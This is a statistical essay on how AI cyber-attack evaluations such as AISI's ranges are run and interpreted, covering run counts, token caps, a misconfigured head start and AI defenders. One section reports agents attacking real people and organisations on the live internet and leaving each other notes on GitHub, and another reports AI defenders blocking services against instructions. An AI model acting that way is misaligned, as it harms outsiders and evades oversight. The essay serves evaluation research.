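With ten runs for each model, a single run changes the observed completion rate by ten percentage points. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported two completions for GPT-5.5, one fewer than AISI's figure in May.

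### Is six out of ten better than three out of ten?

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of its ten runs, and the first version in three of ten. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur more than a third of the time. Fisher's exact test calculates this by treating the nine completions as randomly distributed among the 20 runs. There are 167,960 ways to distribute them, and in 31,060 of those (18.5%) the first version gets three or fewer. Doubling that percentage, to include equally large gaps in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.37.

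The newer version's estimated completion rate on the range is 30 percentage points higher, but a 95% interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 12 points lower to 60 points higher. The test therefore doesn't show that the versions are equally good.

AISI concludes that later iterations of a model can meaningfully change estimates of what it can do. That is plausible, but the Cooling Tower results provide only weak support for it. Even if the first version had failed all ten runs there, comparing it with the later version's three successes would give a p-value of 0.21.

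If one model completes three runs out of ten, a rival would need to complete nine for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true completion rates are 30% and 60%, ten runs of each model will produce a significant difference only about 12% of the time. Someone who took a non-significant result as proof of no progress would therefore usually be wrong.

A standard formula gives the number of runs that each model needs:

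n = ( 1.96 √( 2m(1 − m) ) + 0.84 √( a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) ) )² / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the two true completion rates and m is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 30% and 60%, the formula gives 42 runs per model. Fisher's test is stricter with small samples and would need nearly 50.

Money is not much of an obstacle. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a run of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 84 runs cost about $7,100, roughly a third of what the Stanford researchers paid their ten professional testers. But detecting smaller differences soon becomes expensive. Telling 30% from 40% takes 356 runs per model, or about $60,500 for both.

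The comparison with Kimi K3 is easier because the gap is larger. UK AISI and CAISI call its performance on The Last Ones "significantly below" that of the leading American models. They show confidence intervals for a separate test of writing exploits, but none for The Last Ones. Kimi K3 completed one run out of ten. Comparing that with seven completions out of ten gives a p-value of 0.02, and comparing it with six gives 0.06. The average number of steps is stronger evidence: Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the leading models 28.5. Even if runs of the same model typically differed from their average by nine steps, the standard error of the gap between two models would be only about four steps. "Significantly" is therefore probably justified, mainly by the difference in steps.

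Ten runs are much better for finding out whether a model can do something at all, because one genuine completion is enough to show that it can. A model with a true completion rate of 26% or more has at least a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. But a model with a rate of 10% will fail all ten runs 35% of the time, so calling a range "unsolved" after ten failures can hide a real ability.

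### Deciding when to stop

Evaluators can use a sound stopping rule instead of fixing the number of runs in advance. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free program that monitors the credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. It stops repeating a task, or testing a whole group of tasks, when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise it continues to the planned limit.

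On public tests of mathematics, science and writing, optstop cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the score estimates. Those tests contain many short tasks, so some estimates quickly become precise while others need more runs. With a single cyber range, fewer runs can be cut. Measuring a 30% completion rate to within ten percentage points either way takes about 80 runs, so a program that required this precision would not stop at ten runs.

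Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare. Suppose testing stops once the 95% Wilson interval is less than 30 percentage points wide. Ten failures in a row would meet this rule, since the interval is then 0% to 28%, but three successes in ten runs would not. The rule would stop early for a weak model and also for one that was just unlucky. AISI recognises this problem, and optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

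### A hundred million tokens

The token cap is part of the test, just as the network is. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so Mythos Preview would have scored zero out of ten with a cap of 10 million.

For the same reason, evaluators can't replace one long run with several short ones. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use the same total as one run of 100 million, but none of the ten could finish. Starting over helps when an agent has taken a wrong turn, but not when it is making progress and needs more time.

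Mythos Preview was still improving at the cap of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have gone further with more. Its three completions in ten runs are therefore an estimate of its success rate within that budget, and probably underestimate what it could do with a larger one.

Giving every model the same token cap makes a comparison repeatable, but the ranking could still depend on the size of the cap. AISI found that newer models generally gain more from extra tokens, so a low cap tends to hide their advantage. METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests AI models, argues more generally that a raw score is fine when extra spending hardly changes it, but that a measure has to take spending into account when extra spending raises the score a lot. AISI's charts help because they show the average number of steps completed at every budget up to the cap.

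The agent's software also affects how much a model can do with each token. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers shorter hacking tasks, describes a tool that condenses earlier work so that a model can keep more of it in its limited memory. Without something like this, a model could use many of its tokens rediscovering what it had already found. Evaluators who change both the tool and the token cap won't know which one improved the score.

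The same token budget also costs different amounts with different models. In July, AISI estimated that a full run cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese models. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one completion would be 76%. DeepSeek didn't complete the range in AISI's test, but ten runs are too few to rule out a 2% success rate. A token cap works for comparing what models can do in one attempt, but assessing cheap attacks requires spending the same amount of money on each model.

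### Milestones in place of rulings

In a military exercise, the white cell may have to rule on whether an attack worked. In AISI's cyber evaluations, the agent has to find a flag, a string of letters and numbers hidden in the simulated systems, and a program can check the string by the same standard in every run. People still decide things such as what counts as a step, but they do so before the runs begin and can't change those decisions to help a struggling team. They also have to read the transcripts, as AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes, because models sometimes reach a goal in ways the designers didn't intend.

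No model before Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, but the average number of steps completed still distinguished those models. Step counts also show where agents get stuck. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so an evaluator knows where to look in the transcripts.

But the steps form a chain. An agent that can't get past step 12 has little chance to show whether it could manage steps 13 to 32, so one obstacle can determine most of its score. Suppose agent A stalls after step 11 in half its runs and finishes the rest, while agent B always stalls after step 21 or 22. Both average about 21.5 steps, but an attacker who wanted the data would choose A, because B never finishes.

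Reporting how many runs reached each obstacle and how many got past it would help, because it would show that A has trouble with one step and is excellent afterwards. However, few runs reach the last steps, so there would be the least data on the hardest parts of the attack.

Because the steps form a chain, the 320 possible steps in ten runs are also not 320 separate observations. They provide more detail about each run, but there are still only ten runs, just as the millions of uptime checks at Locked Shields don't increase the number of attempts.

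The steps aren't equally difficult either. TechInformed notes that later ones require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Going from 22 to 28 steps may therefore be a much bigger improvement than going from 11 to 17. Step counts from different ranges are even harder to compare. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, but it remained unsolved after a model had completed all 32 on The Last Ones.

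A step count doesn't show why an agent stalled. As AISI points out, the agent may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have that skill but lose track of a long operation. Evaluators could investigate by starting some runs just before the obstacle, with the passwords and notes that a successful run would have collected. If the agent then gets through easily, the length of the operation was probably the problem. Those runs would form a separate series because they start from a different position.

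Finally, the steps follow one route that the designers planned. An agent that found a shortcut to the database might miss several checkpoints and score lower on steps than one that followed the plan, although a real attacker would prefer the shortcut. The problem is greater on a network without a planned route, such as AISI's later range, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that range has no deliberately planted way in.

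### What the shaded bands mean

In its charts for The Last Ones, AISI plots each model's average number of steps as a line and shades the area between the model's worst and best runs at each token budget. The shaded band can only stay the same or widen as evaluators add runs, because each new run either falls inside it or extends it. Readers can easily mistake the band for a margin of error, such as a confidence interval for the average, which usually narrows with more runs.

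If all the runs come from the same process, an eleventh has at least a 9 in 11 chance (82%) of falling within the band between the worst and best of the first ten. With only five runs, a sixth has at least a 4 in 6 chance (67%) of falling within their band.

Bands based on different numbers of runs are therefore hard to compare. Three of the older models drop from 15 runs to five at 10 million tokens. If the results follow a bell curve, the gap between the best and worst runs averages about 3.5 standard deviations for 15 runs and 2.3 for five. The band would then shrink by about a third even if the agents had become no more consistent. The average line could also jump if the five long runs happened to be better or worse than the rest. AISI marks the change with a dashed line, so readers can allow for it.

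The margin of error for Mythos Preview's average can be roughly estimated without the individual step counts. Three of the ten runs reached step 32 and the average was 22, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. If those seven had all ended at the same step, the standard error of the average would be about 2.2 steps, and the usual 95% interval for a sample of ten would be about 17 to 27 steps. Differences among the seven would widen that interval.

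The shading on another chart in AISI's May post does represent this kind of uncertainty. AISI used a method called the bootstrap, in which it drew new samples from its tasks and runs 1,000 times, recalculated the result each time, and shaded the middle 50% and 95% of the results. The same method would work for the average number of steps on The Last Ones, though with only ten runs the intervals would tend to be somewhat too narrow.

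### Two networks are too few for a trend

That second chart shows time horizons. AISI defines a model's time horizon as how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI calculates it from a large set of shorter hacking tasks and uses it to track progress between models. In May, AISI left The Last Ones and Cooling Tower out of the calculation because they were its only two ranges.

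This was sensible. AISI already regards having only six tasks of eight hours or more as a source of uncertainty, since models might find other long tasks easier or harder. Two networks would be an even smaller sample, however many runs each model made on them.

The time horizon also depends on the token budget. For the strongest models, AISI's estimate rises from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the upward trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI therefore recommends reporting performance at different budgets instead of a single score.

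AISI was also cautious in estimating how far models that anyone can download lag behind the best closed ones. On 70 shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months before it. AISI treated this result as weaker evidence because it came from fewer test environments. The longer lag might mean that GLM-5.2 is worse at sustained attacks, or only that it does poorly on the steps after step 11 on this network.

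## Zero Energy: every run succeeded, and every run shared a fault

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, in every run they completed. Both models can evidently attack this network reliably. But a configuration mistake gave the agents a head start in every run, and repeating the test could not correct for that.

### A network with no planted way in

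Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range has automated security controls, and its builders considered in advance how an attacker might proceed.

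Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planned route. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to know whether a model could find and exploit a route through such a network by itself.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

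GPT-6 Astra began a twelfth run, which an infrastructure failure cut short. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

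The older GPT-5.6 Sol was useful even though it failed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) calls it the control model. If Sol had also succeeded every time, one might suspect that the head start had made the test trivial. If all three models had failed, nobody could have told whether they lacked skill or the network had no way in, which is a risk with any range that has no planted route.

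### What twelve successes establish

Twelve successes in twelve runs do not mean that the true success rate is 100%. An agent that fails one run in ten would still have a perfect record 28% of the time. When every run succeeds, the lower end of the Wilson interval is

n / (n + z²)

which for n = 12 is 76%. The stricter Clopper–Pearson method gives 74%. So the data rule out an agent that succeeds only half the time, but not one that fails every fifth run.

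Raising the lower end to 95% would take 73 successes without a failure. At the median price, that would cost about $12,000 and take many more hours of range time. Whether it is worth the money depends on how the result will be used. A defender should prepare for an attacker who succeeds 80% of the time in much the same way as for one who always succeeds. But someone relying on an agent to test a network for weaknesses every week might care a lot about the difference.

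One run of each model would probably have been enough to rank the old model below the new ones. If Sol's true success rate is 5% and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 95%, a single run of each gives the right order 90% of the time. But nobody would have known in advance that the rates were so far apart. If both models had a 50% success rate, Sol would still fail and Astra succeed a quarter of the time.

A few repeats are enough to remove this doubt. If Sol had failed all three of its runs and GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all twelve of its own, chance alone would produce this result about 0.2% of the time, because only one of the 455 ways to distribute three failures among 15 runs gives them all to Sol. We would learn much less about Sol's own success rate, since three failures are compatible with a rate as high as 56%. Thesis9 notes that, according to AISI, Sol might have got in with more time, more tokens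 or different instructions.

A single success was nearly enough to judge whether a model meets OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber abilities. A model meets it if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The criterion doesn't specify how often the model must succeed. AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. The eleven further successes made a fluke much less likely, but they were all against the same target.

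### Time and cost when every run succeeds

Both Astra models completed every run, so the completion rate can't distinguish them. Even if GPT-6 Astra's true rate were 90% and its successor's 99%, GPT-6 Astra would still complete all eleven runs 31% of the time. Zero Energy's completion rate is also of little further use for measuring progress, since no later model can exceed 100%.

GPT-6 Astra's median run took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's and cost 2.6 times as much. Slower OpenAI servers during GPT-6 Astra's runs could have made them longer but not more expensive, because cost depends on the number of tokens used and their price. Dividing median cost by median time gives about $10 an hour for GPT-6 Astra and $11 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so slow servers probably explain little of the gap in time, unless the two models' tokens had different prices.

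The fastest run got most of the attention, and Constantin's headline mentions only its five hours, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took almost three times as long. The fastest time also depends on the number of runs, as do the shaded bands in AISI's charts, and 100 runs would probably have produced a faster one. The fastest time helps a defender estimate how little time there might be to react, but the median is better for comparing models.

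The gap between the fastest and the median run roughly indicates how much the times vary. If the times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the fastest of twelve runs is on average about 1.6 standard deviations below the median, which would mean that two-thirds of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs take between 8 and 30 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's times are equally spread out, comparing one run of each model would put the two in the wrong order about one time in seven. With twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra and eleven of GPT-6 Astra, a 95% interval for the ratio of the medians goes from about 1.4 to 5.4, so GPT-6.2 Astra is very probably faster, but by how much is uncertain.

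An estimate like this is unreliable when it rests on one extreme value, and the full list of times would allow a better one. With twelve times sorted from shortest to longest, the true median lies between the third and the tenth with 96% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution. If evaluators publish all the times, readers can therefore calculate the margin of error themselves.

### The run that broke off

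GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run can count in two ways:

| Treatment of the broken run | Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| Failure | 11 of 12 | 65% to 99% |

Treating it as missing is right if, as AISI says, the breakdown had nothing to do with the agent, because the failure then provides no information about the agent's skill. Here the choice hardly matters, because GPT-6 Astra did very well by either count. Reporting both counts is still good practice, since it shows readers how much the result depends on the evaluator's judgment.

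The choice can matter a great deal with weaker agents. If an agent succeeds in half its runs, and the evaluators blame half of its failures on the infrastructure and drop them, the reported success rate rises from 50% to 67%. They could do this innocently, because people look harder for a technical excuse when a run has gone badly.

Evaluators can avoid this by writing the rule before the series starts. If a run stops because the host computer loses power, they could count it as missing and replace it. A run in which the agent crashes the server it was trying to break into should count as a failure, since a real attacker would have the same problem. Anyone deciding a doubtful case should see the error logs but not how far the agent had got.

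Infrastructure failures can also distort the times, because longer runs have more chances to fail. If a run has a 0.2% chance of failing each hour, failures will stop about 3% of runs that would last 15.4 hours and 8% of those that would last 42.6 hours. Losing more of the slow runs makes the model look faster than it is. One lost run barely affects a median, though. Even if GPT-6 Astra's missing run would have been the slowest, its median would move only from the sixth-shortest time to halfway between the sixth and seventh, while an average could have changed much more.

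### The same head start twelve times

According to Thesis9, a misconfiguration gave the agents more initial access to the company's internal systems than intended. They still had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold inside.

Because every run began with the same fault, the runs agreed with one another perfectly well. The lower bound of 76% is a statement about the network as AISI actually ran it. To succeed from the intended starting point, an agent would have to gain a foothold first, so its success rate would be

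P(gains a foothold) × P(succeeds from the foothold)

Zero Energy provides good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is likely to succeed once it has a foothold, but no number of runs with this fault could show how often it would gain one. If it gained a foothold in 20% of attempts and then succeeded 90% of the time, it would complete 18% of its runs.

Despite the fault, the test showed what an agent can do once it has a foothold in the network. That is worth knowing because attackers often get one, for instance with a stolen laptop or a phishing email, but it is slightly different from what AISI meant to measure. In the next version of the range, AISI will run separate tests from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. Multiplying the two success rates will then give a fair estimate for the whole attack, provided that the foothold an agent gains for itself is about as good as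 the one AISI supplies.

The comparison with Sol is also still fairly sound. Sol failed despite the head start, so the outer defences can't explain its failure. But the head start could have changed the size of the gap between the models. Perhaps none of the three could have got in from outside, in which case all of them would have scored zero.

In a military exercise, the controllers in the white cell would have had a good chance of catching such a mistake during play. They watch what the red team does, and one of them would probably ask how the attackers had reached a server that was supposed to be out of bounds. The white cell could then close the gap and send the attackers back, or let the foothold stand and tell everyone to treat it as the result of an earlier intrusion. Either ruling would save the training but make the result harder to interpret.

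Evaluators should not make such a ruling in the middle of a trial series. If they notice the fault during the fifth of twelve runs and repair it, the last eight runs take place under different conditions from the first four, and they have two short series instead of one long one. To get a clear answer, they can either finish the series with the fault and describe it accurately, or repair it and start again from the first run.

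Someone still has to notice a fault, and a trial series makes that harder. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin. Six of the twelve runs must have lasted at least 15.4 hours each and the other six at least 5.3, a total of more than 120 hours. Four days have only 96 hours, so some runs must have happened at the same time on separate copies of the range. Parallel runs save time, but a mistake in the master copy can spread to all of them before anyone has read the first log.

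A design review is unlikely to catch a mistake made while setting up the network. A pilot run that somebody follows from start to finish, as a controller would, is more likely to catch it. So is a small program that lists every machine the agent can reach at the start of a run and compares that list with the intended one. This comparison would probably have revealed the fault at Zero Energy within minutes.

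### Nobody defending, and only one network

Zero Energy had automated controls but no security team to investigate and respond to alarms. Thesis9 points out that the test therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access on a live network.

With defenders present, speed could affect the completion rate. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance each hour of discovering the intruder and throwing it out. An attack lasting 15.4 hours would then escape discovery 45% of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours only 11% of the time. Two agents with the same completion rate on the undefended range would have very different rates on the defended range. The 5% is only an illustration, and a slow, careful attacker might be harder to notice than a fast one. Still, the possible effect of speed is a good reason to record the time of every run, even when all of them succeed.

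The range was also a single, fairly small network with no cloud systems or real users. That could make an attack easier because the agent has less to navigate, or harder because it has fewer ways in, with no employees who might open a malicious attachment. AISI regards Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones, but can't quantify the difference.

Other tests suggest that the choice of target matters a lot. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, has a benchmark called FrontierCyber that uses real software and hardware without planted weaknesses. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model did better than Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top "Elite" level. These challenges differ from breaking into a company network, so the results don't contradict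 AISI's, but they show that a model with a perfect record on one hardened target can fail on many others.

AISI says readers should treat Zero Energy as "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models can probably do more than they showed there. This is a reasonable view of the models' abilities, but it doesn't apply to their success rate on other networks, which may well be lower.

### Before and after the internet was cut off

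The agents on Zero Energy had no internet access, a change from AISI's earlier practice. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in July 2026 in which agents attempted a hacking challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The agents had not escaped from the test environment. CyberScoop quotes AISI as saying that it had intentionally permitted internet access, "as was standard in our cyber testing".

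Repetition helped to expose this behaviour, which appeared in ten of 122 runs, or 8%. At that rate, a single run would usually have shown nothing unusual, and a series of twelve would have missed the problem 36% of the time. These figures are rough, because the runs involved seven models on two ranges, and some models may have been much more prone to it than others.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, that most testing could resume with real-time monitoring of runs and tighter limits on internet access. The monitoring was therefore in place before the GPT-6.2 Astra runs in November. But it was meant to catch agents that went beyond their task, and an agent that uses a foothold it has by mistake is still within its task.

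The new rules make it harder to compare results across the year. With the internet, an agent could read about known vulnerabilities and download tools that it otherwise had to remember or write. Working offline probably makes an attack harder, so the Astra models' success is, if anything, more impressive than the same result would have been in the spring. But when a later model does worse than an earlier one, working offline may be part of the reason.

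Internet access can also make runs depend on one another. CyberScoop reports that agents sometimes collaborated, with one model leaving public notes for another on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Resetting the range doesn't delete these notes, so an agent in a later run could start with knowledge from an earlier one. The offline tests are better experiments in this respect, although they are less like a real attack.

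Monitoring also creates a new kind of broken run, in which staff stop an agent because it is about to attack something outside the range. These runs aren't missing at random, since the most aggressive agents are the most likely to be stopped. Leaving them out could bias the success rate, and counting them as failures would underestimate what the agent can do, so it is safest to report them separately.

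AISI could measure the effect of the new rules by running an older model offline on a range that the model has already attacked with internet access. Reliably detecting a drop in completion rate from 65% to 35% would take about 43 runs under each set of rules. AISI usually ran each model only ten times on The Last Ones, and making the other 33 runs under the old rules would mean giving the agents internet access again.

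## Generated networks and AI defenders: scenarios made for repetition

Zero Energy took five months to build, and it is a single network that nobody defends. Two research teams worked on these limits in 2026. One automatically generated hundreds of networks, and the other added an AI agent that defends the network during the attack. Both approaches suit repeated trials, but the results so far come from fewer independent observations than one would expect from the headline numbers.

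### Building networks from single vulnerabilities

Security researchers publish many small practice environments, each containing one program with a known vulnerability. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that joins these into networks where an attacker has to break into three machines in a row.

Two vulnerabilities that work separately may not work in sequence. If the first only lets the attacker read files, and the second requires running commands from inside the network, the attack stops. So an AI agent first attacks each environment separately and records what access it needed and what it gained. This worked for 239 of 257 environments.

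The system then fills in five templates, each with three layers (for example public servers, internal applications and data) and one empty slot per layer. Software fills the slots in order, checking that the attacker would by then have what each vulnerability requires. It rejected 92% of 23,789 proposals and kept 1,840 candidate networks. Finally, an agent with written instructions for each break-in attacked every candidate from start to finish. A program checked that the agent reached three hidden objectives in the right order, which it did in 1,148 networks.

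The last check is essential. In a sample of 200 candidates, 190 had all their machines and services running properly, but the agent completed the attack on only 120 of these, even with retries. Without the check, the benchmark would have included the other 70 without anyone knowing whether they could be solved. *ScenarioForge* (2026) also tests whatever a language model proposes. When a leading model wrote scenarios directly, at best 41 of 50 built successfully.

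The check keeps a network only if one particular model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, can complete the attack with instructions. Kimi K3 tried 150 of the rejected networks and solved 12. Some rejected networks were therefore solvable but too hard for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which probably makes the remaining set a little easier than it should be.

The checking took about 26 minutes of machine time per accepted network, including the time spent on rejected ones.

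### Depth, size and information

The 1,148 networks contain 287 different chains of three vulnerabilities. Each chain appears in four networks, with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines, and only the surrounding machines differ. Jiang and colleagues also tested the agents at three levels of information. At the lowest level, an agent got an entry address and a goal. At the next, it also got a map of the network. At the highest, it was told which services and known vulnerabilities to attack and got any passwords it needed. Each agent had one run of up to an hour on each network at each level.

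| Success rate | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine, full information | 73.8% | 62.8% | 57.8% | 44.3% |
| All three machines, full information | 55.7% | 41.2% | 36.2% | 23.5% |
| All three, address and goal only | 15.4% | 10.8% | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| All three, with a map | 20.1% | 14.9% | 11.7% | 6.6% |
| All three, full information, 7 machines | 60.8% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 29.0% |
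| All three, full information, 12 machines | 57.3% | 42.8% | 37.6% | 25.8% |
| All three, full information, 31 machines | 53.9% | 39.4% | 34.1% | 22.5% |
| All three, full information, 50 machines | 50.2% | 36.0% | 30.6% | 19.2% |

Information made the biggest difference. Giving the models full information instead of a map roughly tripled the success rate, perhaps partly because they had memorized how to exploit vulnerabilities that they could now look for by name.

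Increasing the network from 7 to 50 machines lowered each agent's score by about ten points. On the largest networks, the median run took about an hour for every agent except GPT-5.6-Luna, so a longer time limit might reduce the drop.

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that between 24.5% and 47% of the runs that got into the first machine failed to finish. The completion rate falls with depth mainly because an agent has to succeed three times; all four agents did better on the later machines than on the first. Kimi K3 broke into the first machine in 74% of runs, and into the second and third in 87% of the runs that reached them. The other three agents averaged 73–81% on each of the later machines.

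### Why 1,148 networks are not 1,148 scenarios

The four networks built around one chain require the same three break-ins in the same order. An agent that can't exploit the second vulnerability will fail in all four. The checking stage suggests that this effect is strong. Its 1,840 candidates were 460 chains in four versions each, and the 1,148 that passed were 287 chains in four versions each, so the four versions of a chain apparently always passed or failed together.

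If ρ is the correlation between results on two versions of a chain, the whole set provides as much information about new chains as

1,148 / (1 + 3ρ)

independent networks. With ρ = 0.8 this is 338, and with ρ = 1 it is 287. Jiang and colleagues handle this correctly in their analysis. They treat the 287 chains as the sample and put a margin of 8 points on either side of each success rate, where 1,148 independent networks would have given a margin of 4.

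Even 287 is somewhat too high. The chains use 213 vulnerabilities, about four times each, so an agent that can't exploit one of them fails on about four chains, or 16 networks.

Hoeffding's inequality, the method behind the 8-point margin, assumes almost nothing about the data, so its margins are too wide here. It gives a margin of 16 points for the difference between two agents, which is larger than any gap between neighbours in the ranking (14.5, 5.0 and 12.7 points). The ordinary 95% margin for that difference would be about 8 points even if the two agents' results on the same chain were unrelated, and smaller if they tended to fail on the same chains. The shared vulnerabilities widen this margin by an unknown amount. So Kimi K3's lead and GPT-5.6-Luna's last place are probably real, but the order of the two agents in the middle could be due to chance.

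With one run per condition, the table can't show how much an agent's result on a given network varies. This matters because *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another set of test networks, found high variation from run to run. The team's collection of recorded attacks provides some of the missing data, since it includes two runs of Kimi K3 with full information on nearly every network. If a share s of those pairs disagree, the average of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success on a network, is s/2.

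A scenario family is a set of scenarios that share a solution but differ in their surroundings. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (*Capture the Flags*, 2026) made families from 16 small hacking challenges written in Python. They produced 24 versions of each by renaming variables, adding useless code or scrambling the program, and ran 13 model configurations five times on every version. Renaming had little effect. Adding several kinds of useless code at once reduced the average success rate to 64%, and scrambling reduced it to below 30%.

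Honarvar and colleagues stress that a family tests whether an agent understands the problem or depends on superficial features, and doesn't test new skills. A range team could do something similar by changing machine names, addresses and passwords between runs, which would expose an agent that had memorised a solution. The team would still need new chains to learn how the agent does on other networks.

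### The same network with and without a defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put an AI attacker and an AI defender on the same network. The attacker always used Claude Opus 4.6. The defender used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

The first tests took place on an open platform, MHBench, and lasted an hour each. The attacker had to collect flags, one per machine. The researchers tried a single defender on one important machine, a separate defender on every machine, and a single defender controlling all the machines. They report one result for each combination.

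| Defence | Flags taken, 6 machines | Flags taken, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 | 18 to 21 |
| A defender on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 | 0 |

The two defender models did equally well, apart from a difference of one flag in one arrangement. On the larger network, the defenders held the attacker to zero flags by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable, even though their instructions told them to keep the services running. If ordinary users couldn't reach the servers either, a team at Locked Shields would have lost most of its availability points for the same defence. Any trial with a defender therefore needs to measure availability as well as the attacker's success.

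The results also show why the undefended condition matters. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues score a defender by the share of flags the attacker didn't get. A defender on one database machine scored 33% because the attacker took 20 of 30 flags. But the attacker had also taken 20 with no defender, so the defender had no measured effect.

The second set of tests used two unpublished scenarios from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for armed forces and governments. One imitates a corporate network, and the other is a military intelligence scenario involving a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender got a 30-minute head start.

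| Network | Defender | Time | Machines compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, first session | 5 h 04 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 09 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None, several sessions | about 48 h in total | all 15, plus one extra |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
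| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that the Opus defender reduced the number of compromised machines on the company network by 45%, from 11 to 6. But the figure of 11 comes from the attacker's more successful of two undefended sessions. In the other, some workstations crashed and the attacker also ended with six. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, reports 2 to 12 compromised machines in ten sessions on an enterprise network, using the same attacking model with different instructions. A difference of five machines between two single sessions is therefore weak evidence that the defender helped.

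On the military network, the number of compromised machines fell from 16 to none, but the network was attacked for 48 hours without a defender and for less than seven with one. The first undefended session lasted 4 hours and 10 minutes and compromised only three machines, so the fall over similar lengths of time is from three to none.

The Opus and alias2-mini defenders both have a score of zero, but the logs show that only the Opus defender did much to stop the attacker. It noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and had blocked it 16 minutes later, and the attacker then spent six hours trying to get around the block without success. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker still failed because the scenario already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts.

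In *Synthetic APTs*, all ten sessions on the enterprise network ended in compromise, and all ten on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. If the network made no difference, a split this clean would occur about once in 92,000 times. The choice of defender had no visible effect on who won. However, every session had a defender and lasted about six hours. The attacker had earlier needed 48 hours with no opposition, so it might have failed on the military network in six hours even without a defender.

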